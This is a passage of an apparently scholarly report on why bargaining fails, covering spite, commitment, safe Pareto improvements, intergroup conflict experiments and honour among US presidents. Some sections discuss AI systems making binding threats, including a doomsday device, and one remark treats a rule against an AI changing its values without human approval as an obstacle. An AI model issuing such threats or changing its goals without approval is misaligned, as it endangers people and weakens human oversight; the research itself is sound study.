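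The two problems need different remedies. Below a weight of 1/3, A and B could toss a coin to decide which of them gets to insist. Nobody would have to enforce the result, since a loser who expects the winner to insist does best by yielding. Above 1/3, the loser would insist anyway. A mediator who merely suggested a settlement would fail for the same reason, and the two sides would need a binding contract to split the prize. Above a weight of 1, they wouldn't sign even such a contract, because they would rather have 10 each than 50 each.

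Risk-seeking never has this effect. However much A enjoys gambling, it prefers a certain 30 to a certain 10, so it will yield if it is sure enough that B will insist. If A's utility is the cube of its payoff, for example, A yields when $q$ is above 89 per cent.

If only A has a spite weight above 1/3, and B knows it, B yields and A gets 70. This is also why games like Chicken can favour the evolution of spite. If B instead takes A for an ordinary player who will probably yield, B insists and they fight, with ruinous results. As in the lawsuits, spite benefits a player only when the other side can see it.

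### Commitments that come too early to change

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni describes how AI systems might end up fighting over incompatible demands. Two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out about the other's.

DiGiovanni argues that each system may worry about being exploited if it tries to avoid this by promising to drop its demand when the other has made an incompatible one. If the other side knows that a system will back down, it has good reason to make an incompatible demand, so an unconditional demand may look safer.

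Better transparency doesn't necessarily help either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who each submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the paper's example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting between employers who prefer different times. If the assistants don't agree on a time, there is no meeting.

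One sensible program demands the meeting time its employer prefers, but accepts the other time if the opponent's code always demands it. The best reply to that program is one that always demands its own employer's preferred time. If each side thinks the other is likely to submit the flexible program, both will submit the inflexible one, and the meeting won't happen. The programs can read each other's code, but only after it is too late for anyone to change them.

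An unforgiving agent would rather punish than compromise, so it insists at every value of $q$ in the Chicken game, as if it had made such a commitment. Learning that the other side has already committed may deter someone who is still considering it, so an early warning could prevent the clash between the union and the employer. But it wouldn't stop two unforgiving agents who want different things.

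### How stubborn types survive

Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, found that flexible bargainers need not replace stubborn ones, even though stubborn bargainers sometimes get into disastrous fights.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models drawn-out bargaining in which a few players are obstinate and never change their demand. Ordinary players then have a reason to pretend to be obstinate too, because an opponent who believes them may give in. Each side waits for the other to stop pretending, so the model resembles a war of attrition, as Levin (2006) points out in lecture notes of the same title. The delay is wasteful, but Abreu and Gul show that it disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate player falls to zero.

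When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added obstinate types to a laboratory bargaining experiment in *Bargaining and reputation*, participants copied the obstinate types' demands. Some participants, however, gave way in their first demand.

Abreu and Gul assumed that obstinate players exist. Abreu and Sethi asked whether such players would last if more successful types became more common over time. They assumed that rational players lose some of their payoff because their behaviour is more sophisticated, and found that every stable population then includes some obstinate players, however small the loss is.

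The Chicken game gives a rough idea of why. Suppose everyone in a population calculates carefully and insists half the time. Insisting and yielding then both earn 40 on average. Someone who always insists also earns 40 on average but avoids the effort of calculating, so such people will spread.

In a simple game where players can't see what their opponents are doing, calculating has no benefit. Players who stick to a fixed demand, together with players who always yield, would eventually drive out those who calculate. In Abreu and Sethi's model, players bargain over time and can react to each other, so calculating has some value.

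Stubborn players don't necessarily do much damage. In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, an earlier version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001) report that stable populations can fall anywhere between agreeing immediately and losing the entire prize. Stubborn players are most common near those two extremes. Presumably, a population of stubborn people can avoid conflict if their demands are compatible.

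Abreu and Sethi's obstinate players survive because stubbornness takes little reasoning, and they needn't enjoy punishing anyone. Clifton and colleagues cite them as an example of how unforgiving agents could persist, since they behave the same way as players who do enjoy it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* has the related result that spiteful or altruistic preferences that are stable among rational players are no longer the only stable possibility once players can simply commit to an action.

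In the Chicken game, a player who always insists out of habit behaves just like one with a spite weight of 0.4. Telling them apart would require changing the payoffs. If a fight left each side with 0 instead of 10, the spiteful player would yield to an opponent who was sure to insist, but the habitual player would still insist.

### Making failure less destructive

If incompatible demands are hard to prevent, the two sides might still agree on a less destructive outcome for when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term in a study of people who leave their bargaining to representatives. DiGiovanni's examples include single combat, in which two champions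 fight in place of their armies, and a possible modern equivalent in which two AI systems honour the outcome of a simulated war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such improvements using what they call renegotiation programs. Each program contains a default strategy, which is what its owner would have done anyway, and a set of fallback outcomes that it would accept if the defaults clash. Two such programs first compute the outcome their defaults would produce together. If that outcome is wasteful, they compare their sets of fallbacks and carry out one that appears in both. If the sets don't overlap, they carry out the defaults.

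In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fight for control without the doomsday device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every player will get at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could gain without another losing. In the Chicken game that payoff is 30, which a player gets by yielding to an opponent who insists. Two players who both insist would therefore get at least 30 each instead of 10, if such an outcome is available, perhaps as a smaller fight. Their clash would then destroy at most 40 instead of 80.

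Falling back on an even split after a clash would be better for both sides, but it would encourage them to insist on their demands. If A is known to accept 50 each after a clash, B can insist and get 70 if A yields and 50 if A doesn't. With a fallback of 30 each, B gets 30 if both insist, the same as it would have got by yielding. A can therefore offer this fallback without rewarding B for insisting, and the two sides don't have to agree on what would be fair.

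### Doubts about the guarantee

The proof assumes that players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different code. It also assumes that players include a fallback if they expect to do equally well with or without it.

The most disputed assumptions are about beliefs. Each player has to be certain that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback, for example by accepting fewer outcomes in return. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that punishment would be pointless, because none of the fallbacks that A adds would be both better for B and worse for A than what would have happened otherwise.

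This argument now looks weaker. In a comment on *Update for readers*, a post that explains the result more plainly, one of its authors calls the argument "pretty questionable" and credits the objection to Lukas Finnveden. In July 2026 the authors also toned down the post's claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

The program offers its fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate, however greedy, so B loses little by holding out for its favourite outcomes. To fix this, the author suggests offering the fallback only to opponents who don't harden their position in response, but isn't very confident that this will work.

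DiGiovanni also worries that players may make higher demands if they expect a fallback to limit their losses from a clash. He doesn't work this out for Chicken, but it can happen there. If both players know that a clash will leave them with 30 each, insisting earns 70 against a player who yields, while yielding earns 50. Against a player who insists, both choices earn 30. Insisting is never worse, so both may well insist and get 30 each, whereas two self-interested players averaged 40 in the mixed equilibrium without a fallback. The fallback improves the outcome for any given pair of strategies, but it can still leave both players worse off if it changes the strategies they choose.

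Players can avoid this by making the same demands they would have made if they had known the other side would refuse to take part. DiGiovanni calls this foreknowledge independence, and regards it as an open question whether players would insist on it before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement.

He expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks there is a real chance that someone will accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might strictly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a new goal designed to limit the damage from threats.

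### What the guarantee is worth to a spiteful player

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't discuss spite, but they measure payoffs by each player's own preferences, so one can apply their result to spiteful players too. The calculations that follow extend their work and are not claims they make.

For a player with spite weight $s$, the worst efficient outcome is still to yield while the other insists, which has a utility of $30 - 70s$. If both players have this weight, an outcome that gives each of them $x$ has a utility of $x(1-s)$. The amount that the result guarantees to each player is therefore

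$$x = \frac{30 - 70s}{1 - s}.$$

| Spite weight of both players | Guaranteed to each | Largest material loss after a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 80 |

The guarantee is that a player will do no worse than if they had given in. At a weight of 1/3, the player would just as soon fight as give in, so the guarantee is worth very little, no more than the fight itself. Chicken turns into the Prisoner's Dilemma at the same weight for the same reason.

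At this point, there are still outcomes that both sides prefer to fighting. Two players with a spite weight of 0.5 would both rather have 30 each than 10 each, but it is no longer safe for either of them to offer this. Even if B's spite weight is only 0.25, B gets a utility of 22.5 from a fallback of 30 each and only 12.5 from giving in, so the offer would reward B for refusing to give in. To avoid that, A would have to reduce the fallback to 16.7 each. If A doesn't know how spiteful B is, A doesn't know which fallback is safe to offer.

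Players who can read each other's code could instead each submit a program that yields if the other side's program is identical and insists otherwise. If both did this, they would get 50 each, and neither could gain by switching as long as their spite weights were below 1. But they would have to choose the same program independently, and renegotiation was attractive because it required less coordination than this.

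The guarantee holds up much better for risk-seekers. They can still get a certain 30 by yielding to an insistent opponent, so the result still guarantees them something as good as that.

Spite is also a problem for surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. A surrogate goal makes an AI system want to prevent something harmless, such as the simulation of clouds in Clifton and colleagues' example, so that anyone who wants to threaten the system can threaten to do that instead of harming what its owners value. If the system gives in to both kinds of threat equally often, a self-interested threatener will choose whichever is easier to carry out.

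A spiteful threatener may prefer the real threat to the harmless one. Suppose that the real threat would cost B 10 to carry out and do 40 of damage to A, the system's owner, while the harmless one would cost B 9. With a spite weight of 0.25, B's satisfaction at the damage is worth 10, which cancels out the cost of the real threat, so B prefers it. The harmless threat could still appeal to B if its spite were directed at the AI system itself, because the system really would hate the clouds.

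## Aggression towards outsiders in experiments and simulations of group conflict

So far, this report has treated each side in a dispute as a single agent with one set of preferences. But gangs, tribes and nations consist of people who each have to decide whether to fight, and someone who joins a raid risks their life for gains that mostly go to others. A group can't fight unless enough of its members are willing to take that risk.

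People might take part in a costly group conflict because they want to help their own group, or out of outgroup aggression, a willingness to pay to harm members of another group because they belong to it. Outgroup aggression is like spite, but directed at a particular group. Psychologists call the two motives "ingroup love" and "outgroup hate", and they often occur separately. *Ingroup love or outgroup hate* (Brewer, 1999) discusses Gordon Allport's observation that people become attached to their own group before they form any attitude to particular outsiders, and that this attachment needn't make them hostile to anyone.

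### What each motive does to the bargaining range

Suppose that side A in the standard example (a prize of 100, even chances and costs of 20 for each side) is a group of ten people who share the prize equally if they win. Each member who fights bears a cost of 2, and each one who stays at home lowers A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A member who fights adds 5 to the group's expected winnings, but their own share of this is only 0.5, less than the cost of 2, so a self-interested member stays at home.

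Now suppose that members value each unit that goes to a fellow member at $a$, and dislike each unit that goes to side B with a spite weight of $s$. By joining, a member gains 0.5, brings fellow members 4.5, and takes 5 from B. The member fights if

$$0.5 + 4.5a + 5s > 2.$$

Either motive can make members fight on its own. Concern for each other is enough if $a$ is above 1/3, and hostility is enough if $s$ is above 0.3.

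Members who care about each other value both a settlement and a victory more, so A's reservation share stays at 30, but hostility towards B raises it, as any other spite would. Hostility has more effect when members care little about each other, because each of them gets only a tenth of what A wins but resents everything B gets. The group bargains like a single agent with a spite weight of $10s/(1+9a)$.

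| Value placed on a fellow member's gain | Least spite weight at which members fight | Least the group accepts | Width of range for two such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 60 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 51 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 42 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Two groups have no settlement that both would accept if they can only get their members to fight by making them hate the other side. When members fight out of loyalty to their own group, the range of settlements both sides would accept is as wide as it is between two self-interested individuals. These groups may still end up fighting because of hidden information or broken promises, and loyalty makes the fight possible. *Intergroup conflict*, an overview of research on humans and other animals, mentions evidence that chimpanzees strengthen their ties by grooming and sharing food before they meet another group, and that stronger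 ties help them act together in the violence that follows.

Konrad and Morath (2012) found a similar trade-off in *Evolutionarily Stable In-Group Favoritism and Out-Group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, which models the preferences that would survive natural selection when two groups compete. Many combinations of favouritism and spite are stable in the model, and the combinations with more favouritism towards the ingroup have less spite towards the outgroup.

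### A game that separates the motives

Someone who goes to war for their country usually helps it and harms the enemy at the same time, so we can't tell from their behaviour which they wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game in which players can help their own group without harming the other. Two groups of three play it, and each player can keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it to both help their own group and harm the other. The table gives the payoffs in euros from a later version of the game.

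| Choice | Player | Each of two fellow members | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help own group | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Help own group and harm the other | +20 | +20 | −20 |

Keeping the money is always best for the player, while contributing is always best for the group. The harmful option helps the player's own group no more than the harmless one and costs a contributor nothing extra, so contributors with even the slightest spite towards the other group should choose it.

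In an older game, players could help their own group only by harming the other group, and they put about 30 per cent of their money into doing so. This fell to about 6 per cent when Halevy and colleagues added a way to help their own group without harming the other. Most of what had looked like aggression was apparently a wish to help the player's own group.

Total contributions also rose when people could help without doing harm. Some players in the older game had probably kept their money to avoid hurting anyone. For example, a player might value a fellow member's euro at 0.6 and an outsider's at 0.2. To this player, the harmful option is worth 32, keeping the money is worth 40, and the harmless option is worth 44.

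In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” in Repeated Interaction Between Groups*, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) had groups play a game repeatedly, and made half of them start with several rounds of heightened conflict. Players still rarely chose the harmful option once they had a harmless one.

However, these groups had existed for only a few minutes, and their members had no reason to dislike each other. The result shows that dividing people into groups isn't enough to make them hostile, but we can infer little from it about Chicago gangs.

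### Groups with a history

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, including Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, whose rivalry is perhaps the fiercest in the league. This time 56 per cent of players helped only their own group and 23 per cent chose the harmful option, about four times the earlier rate.

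But hatred of a rival club doesn't seem to be the reason. Weisel and Böhm matched some fans with the arch-rival's supporters, some with supporters of a club that was no special rival, and some with another group of fans of their own club. The opponent's club made no difference to how often fans chose to do harm. Football fans may simply be more competitive than students, or these fans may have taken the choice less seriously. Only six of the 395 were paid according to their decisions, so the €40 was worth about 60 cents on average.

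The rivalry did matter in another version, in which an option that gave €20 to everyone in both groups replaced the harmful one. Players who helped only their own group were refusing to help the other group, even though doing so would have cost them nothing extra. Overall, 35 per cent of fans refused, compared with 60 per cent of those facing an arch-rival.

Weisel and Böhm then repeated the study with 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's mainstream parties. Rivalry between these parties again made people less willing to help but no more willing to harm. Students were much more hostile to supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that they considered morally opposed to their own. About half of the contributors who could harm NPD supporters did so, and 85 per cent of the contributors who could help them refused.

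People evidently see a difference between harming someone and refusing them free help, perhaps because they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do. Under the definition of spite used here, the two should be equally attractive, because both leave the other person €20 worse off than they could have been. According to its subtitle, Weisel's related study *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* found that people who have had the opportunity to help another group become less inclined to harm it.

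People's willingness to deny help to outsiders may predict how groups bargain better than their willingness to harm them. A settlement nearly always gives the other side something, and a group can reject it without feeling that it has attacked anyone. If so, experiments on active harm will underestimate how much hostility narrows the bargaining range, even if they accurately measure how many people would start a fight.

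### Attack and defence

People may also fight because they expect the other group to attack. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) separated attack from defence by giving each group only one role. In each round, three attackers and three defenders each had 20 experimental euros and decided how much to contribute to their group's effort. Nobody got their contributions back. If the attackers contributed more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, everyone kept what they hadn't spent.

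The 276 participants contributed an average of about 7.7 to attack and 10.6 to defence. The attackers won 22.5 per cent of the time. The two sides destroyed about 46 per cent of their money, although they could have kept all of it if nobody had contributed.

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| Contribution predicted by De Dreu and colleagues | 10.15 | 9.77 |
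| Success rate | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Success rate predicted | 32.5% | 67.5% |

De Dreu and colleagues predicted what self-interested players would do, but their prediction that attackers would pay 10.15 looks too high. An attacker can win at most 20, so with a success rate of 32.5 per cent, they would win at most 6.5 on average, which is less than they would pay. The real attackers also lost money, paying 7.7 each for average winnings of at most 4.5. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann, 2022) reports a later experiment with a similar contest, in which people contributed more to both attack and defence than game theory predicts.

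Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the attacks. But the attackers could help their own group only by harming the other, so this contest can't show whether the additional motive was loyalty, hostility or a love of winning.

In the 2016 study, the attackers' main difficulty was acting together. When participants could pay to punish members of their own group, the share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 per cent, but attackers wasted more money and their success rate didn't improve. When members of each group decided one after another and could see what the others had done, the attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent.

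This difficulty probably helps to keep the peace. If groups are better at defence than attack, striking first is less advantageous and a wider range of settlements is stable. A leader whom others follow into battle weakens that protection, even if the members are no more hostile than before.

### Threat and retaliation

Attacks become much rarer when the other group can't do harm. *What makes people go to war* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2016) found that people attacked pre-emptively to protect their own group, and that removing the threat from the other group led to full peace. *Social motives in intergroup conflict* (Weisel and Zultan, 2016) found that people's behaviour depended on whether the other group's actions harmed them, not on whether their own actions affected the other group.

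In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) tested this with 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party, who played Halevy and colleagues' game against Republicans. Each participant divided 100 units between the three options, once for the case where the Republicans' harmful contributions would take effect and once for the case where they wouldn't. On average, participants spent 22.5 units on harm when the Republicans could harm them and 16.6 when they couldn't. In both cases, they spent more on helping only their own group than on harm.

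Columbus and colleagues conclude that people mainly retaliate against attacks they expect, a pattern they call parochial reciprocity. Beliefs about what others would do explained 19 per cent of the variation in how much harm participants did, while preferences about other people's welfare explained 5 per cent.

This comparison makes fear of the other side look more important than it was, because the beliefs that mattered most were about fellow Democrats. The figures below compare participants one standard deviation below the average on each measure with those one standard deviation above it, holding the other measures constant.

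| Measure | Units spent on harm if low | Units spent on harm if high |
|---|---|---|
| Harm expected from fellow Democrats | 12.5 | 26.6 |
| Harm expected from Republicans | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| Value placed on Republicans' welfare | 22.3 | 16.7 |

Participants' attitudes to Republicans made more difference than how much harm they expected from Republicans. Participants may have gone along with what they thought other Democrats would do, but people who intend to do harm may also assume that others like them will too.

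Harming the Republicans couldn't protect anyone in this game, because both sides decided without seeing what the other had done. The harm was closer to vengefulness than to self-defence, as it was when people burned a stranger's money because they expected the stranger to burn theirs. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people have learned to retaliate because it gives their group a reputation for toughness, which can prevent later attacks, but they acknowledge that their groups met only once and couldn't build one.

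The 16.6 units spent on harm without a threat also need explaining, since Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk had found complete peace. In their experiment, the other group had no decision to make, whereas the Republicans made one that had no effect. Anger at the Republicans' intentions probably doesn't explain the difference, because Democrats who expected more hostile decisions did not do significantly more harm without a threat. Some participants may have been spiteful, and others may have simply spread their units over all three options.

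Most studies still find little unprovoked aggression between groups. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* notes that it rarely occurs in economic games, and found that suggesting to players that an attack would benefit their own group had no effect. Outside the laboratory, Kunst, Becker and Studzinska (2026) report in *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* on a study of violent extremism in 58 countries. Intentions to use violence in defence of one's group were far more common than intentions to use it offensively. However, people with one kind of intention were also more likely to have the other, and people planning an attack have a reason to describe it as defence.

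### How hostility could spread

It isn't obvious why people would be hostile to outsiders if this leaves them worse off. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer simulation to show how such hostility could have evolved together with altruism towards one's own group. Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either "parochial" (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant.

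| Type | Helps own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Tolerant non-altruists do best within any group. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but shares this with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses out on trade and other contact with outsiders, worth up to 0.026. Parochial altruists suffer both losses and may also die in battle.

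The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant non-altruists at first. The other types appear through random mutation. In every generation, each group meets another under rules that Choi and Bowles set out in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*.

Suppose that half of group A and 30 per cent of group B are parochial altruists, while 40 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B are tolerant. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the product of the tolerant shares, or 24 per cent. Otherwise the meeting is hostile, and the chance that it turns into a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, here 20 per cent, so hostile meetings are less likely to lead to war when the groups are closer in strength.

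If there is a war, A, the stronger side, wins with a probability of 60 per cent, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Either way, each fighter on both sides has a 14 per cent chance of dying. If B loses, each of its remaining members then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap, which is 50 per cent for the gap of 20 points here. With a gap of 40 points, nobody in the losing group would survive. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead.

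The groups then produce their shared benefits, people have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of each group moves to another. Choi and Bowles ran each simulation for 50,000 generations.

Neither hostility towards outsiders nor altruism can spread alone. Hostile people who aren't altruistic lose the benefits of trade and won't fight for their group, while altruists who aren't hostile make sacrifices that benefit others. Parochial altruists, who have both traits, can spread because they win wars. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so parochial altruists tend to win their wars against groups with few people like them. Many of the children who settle the conquered land then inherit the winners' traits.

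The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In one, only 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the other, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch between the two in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most common when between 40 and 70 per cent of people are parochial altruists, because groups are then more likely to differ in strength. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, most groups are hostile but few are weak enough for others to attack.

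The groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation can't bargain, and they fight because one is stronger than the other. In Fearon's model, a difference in strength changes the terms of a settlement but gives neither side a reason to fight. A weak group could give up some of its land to avoid extermination. The simulation therefore explains how hostile preferences might spread in a world without settlements, but it doesn't show how often such preferences would prevent a settlement where groups can bargain.

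### Objections to the simulation

Much of the criticism concerns prehistoric life. Choi and Bowles chose their group sizes, migration rates and death rates to resemble those of hunter-gatherers, but parochial altruism would have had less chance to spread if prehistoric people rarely fought or often moved between groups. Choi and Bowles reply that the simulation doesn't need very much warfare. In its warlike condition, wars kill 3.6 per cent of people in each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. This comparison supports them only if that evidence is roughly representative. In their own tests, larger groups and more migration both made parochial altruists rarer.

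Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, reviewed models of this kind and concluded that their simplifying assumptions limit what they can explain. One of his concerns is that fighters may benefit directly from victory, in which case they aren't altruists. Choi and Bowles had considered this. Fighters in their simulation share in the gains, but the risk of death far outweighs those gains, so almost any fighter would have more children as a different type.

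The model also leaves out how a group may treat its own aggressive members. Columbus and colleagues cite research on the Waorani of Ecuador, who were reluctant to live with their fiercest warriors because this risked revenge raids. If a group's fighters provoke attacks on it, its other members have a reason to restrain them or drive them out. War may also not be needed to explain cooperation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival theories in which humans became cooperative because they raised children or found food together.

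Choi and Bowles claimed only that a genetic tendency to war, if one existed, could have evolved in this way, not that they had found one. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic interpretation implausible. They think the model might still describe how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, and tested this in five studies with 1,121 participants.

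The researchers measured altruism by having people divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by having them divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider. Earlier measures did not separate the two, because a completely selfish person gives nothing to anyone and so appears not to favour their own group.

Some of the results fit the model. Altruism and parochialism were separate traits, and both predicted who would pay to help their own group at the other's expense. Among 193 Dortmund and Schalke fans, those who were both altruistic and parochial contributed most to the conflict. But together with age and gender, the two traits explained only 12 per cent of the variation among the fans, and 4 per cent among 425 Americans who could also help their party's supporters without harming the other party's.

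Parochial altruists were also uncommon. In four of the five studies, more altruistic people were less parochial, and in the fifth there was no relationship. The most common type, at 43 per cent of all measurements, was altruistic and treated insiders and outsiders alike. Only 14 per cent were altruistic and mildly parochial, and strongly parochial people of every kind made up at most 6 per cent.

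The fifth sample most closely resembles the world of the simulation. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues studied 111 Nyangatom, members of a small society in Ethiopia that often has deadly clashes with its neighbours. Some lived near the border and others several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54 per cent of the border group had been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16 per cent of the others. People near the border were more altruistic, as the model predicts, but they weren't more parochial. Almost everyone in both places mildly favoured their own group over a hostile neighbour. People far from the fighting may know enough about it to feel the same way as those near the border, or the conflict may not have changed how parochial people were.

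In a study of 236 Americans, the same person was more parochial towards an outside group they saw as being in serious conflict with their own than towards one they didn't. Choi and Bowles's model doesn't allow for this variation, because each person in it is hostile either to all outsiders or to none. The variation also makes hidden spite harder to detect, because a group that has settled every dispute with one neighbour may still be spiteful towards another. Its record is therefore a poor guide to what a new opponent should offer it.

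## Concern for honour and appetite for risk in national leaders

When two countries negotiate, one person on each side often makes the final decision. If that person hates backing down or likes taking risks, the country bargains accordingly. National leaders don't take part in laboratory games, so researchers have had to look for such preferences in the historical record, where leaders aren't assigned to countries at random.

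### Honour as a cost of backing down

Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, models honour as a loss that a leader suffers by giving way once his reputation is at stake. In the standard example (a prize of 100, even chances and costs of 20 each), suppose that A has made a public threat, so that any compromise now brings A an added loss equal to 10 of the prize. The smallest share A will accept rises from 30 to 40, and the bargaining range narrows from 40 to 30. If the added loss were 40, A would insist on 70 and the range would vanish. Spite on one side alone can't eliminate the range in this example.

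Unlike spite, a concern for honour does not depend on what B gets, and it matters only once A has put its reputation at stake. A leader with a strong sense of honour might therefore enter no more disputes than other leaders but find them harder to leave. Dafoe's model predicts that, once a dispute has begun, such leaders will use force more often, stay in the dispute longer and win more often.

To test this, Dafoe needed leaders who differed in their concern for honour but ran the same country. He chose US presidents because the American South has a well-documented culture of honour. In experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, Southerners reacted to insults with more anger and aggression than other Americans. In surveys, white Southerners were more willing than others to endorse violence, but only where honour was involved. A reputation for fighting back is useful where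 property is easy to steal and the law is weak, and the South's culture of honour seems to have outlasted those conditions.

The Vietnam War is a political example of this. Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the Southern senators, was wary of US involvement because he thought there would be "no turning back". Once the war was under way, Southern leaders in Congress became the firmest opponents of withdrawal.

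### Eleven Southern presidents

Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared 192 disputes between the United States and a single other country from 1816 to 2001 that involved at least a threat or display of force. Of the 34 presidents involved, 11 counted as Southern, from Madison to George W. Bush. Each met at least two of three conditions: being born in the South, growing up there, and spending his political career there before the presidency. These 11 presided over 64 of the disputes.

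To see whether the differences could be due to chance, Dafoe and Caughey repeatedly shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents and counted how often this produced differences at least as large as the real ones.

| | Southern presidents compared with others | How often shuffled labels did as well |
|---|---|---|
| US used force | Nearly twice as often | 3.2% |
| Length of dispute | Nearly twice as long | 8.3% |
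| US won | Nearly three times as often | 4.5% |
| All three together | | 3.0% |

*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016), the published article, reports differences of the same size. Southern and other presidents got into disputes equally often, about 1.6 times a year, as one would expect if honour matters only once a leader's reputation is at stake. Dafoe concludes from his research as a whole that concern for reputation is an extremely important cause of war. The comparison of presidents supports the narrower claim that disputes go differently under Southern presidents once they have started.

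### How much eleven presidents can show

Shuffling the presidents instead of the disputes was sensible because all of Lyndon Johnson's disputes, for example, reflect the same man. The 64 disputes under 11 presidents therefore provide much less evidence than 64 independent observations would. The result is still fragile. Dafoe and Caughey repeated the test in 96 versions, varying which presidents counted as Southern, which disputes they included and which other differences they allowed for. In the median version, 6.7 per cent of shuffles produced a result at least as strong as the real one. For disputes with a single opponent, the figure ranged from 1.5 to 15.3 per cent.

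They also matched each Southern president with a similar president from elsewhere, but there were few to choose from. In the version with the most controls, the 11 Southerners share only seven matches. Martin Van Buren is the match for Madison, Monroe and Polk, and Franklin Roosevelt, who led the country in the Second World War, is the match for Bill Clinton.

The design is more credible because foreign policy rarely decides presidential elections, and three of the Southerners took office only because their predecessors died. Dafoe also considers other ways Southern presidents might differ. If racism made them underestimate foreign opponents, one might expect them to have had more disputes with non-white countries, but such countries made up a slightly larger share of the other presidents' opponents. The pattern also held after allowing for political party.

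A liking for military force is harder to rule out. Dafoe argues that presidents who liked using force would have got into more disputes, and Southern presidents did not. But the count includes disputes that other countries started. If foreign governments took more care not to provoke a belligerent president, he could start more disputes than other presidents and still have the same total. Dafoe also mentions a working paper by Joshi on disputes in which the United States was the target, which found that Southern presidents did not respond with more hostility. This fits poorly with an explanation based on honour, because those are the disputes in which a president would have most reason to feel insulted.

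Individual cases don't settle the matter. Some historians think that Kennedy would not have escalated the Vietnam War as Johnson did, partly because Kennedy didn't see it as a test of his manliness. But a contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10* (2019), a discussion of research on leaders and reputation, points out that researchers have offered at least four explanations of Johnson's decision: he was a Southerner, he thought most threats came from foreign aggression, he had served in the military but seen little combat, and he tended to pay close attention to how others saw him.

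### Honour for its own sake, or as a deterrent

Even if Southern presidents did care more about their reputations, they may not have had a conflict-prone preference. A president may refuse to back down because he would feel disgraced, or because he expects other countries to take advantage of any sign of weakness. Only the first reason is a preference about the dispute itself, since the second is a belief about the future. Similarly, someone may punish to deter others rather than to take revenge.

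Dafoe acknowledges that his model covers both. Southerners might value honour more, have different beliefs about what a concession signals, follow different rules of thumb, or answer to voters who punish weakness. Any of these would make them more reluctant to back down, so all four explanations predict the same three results.

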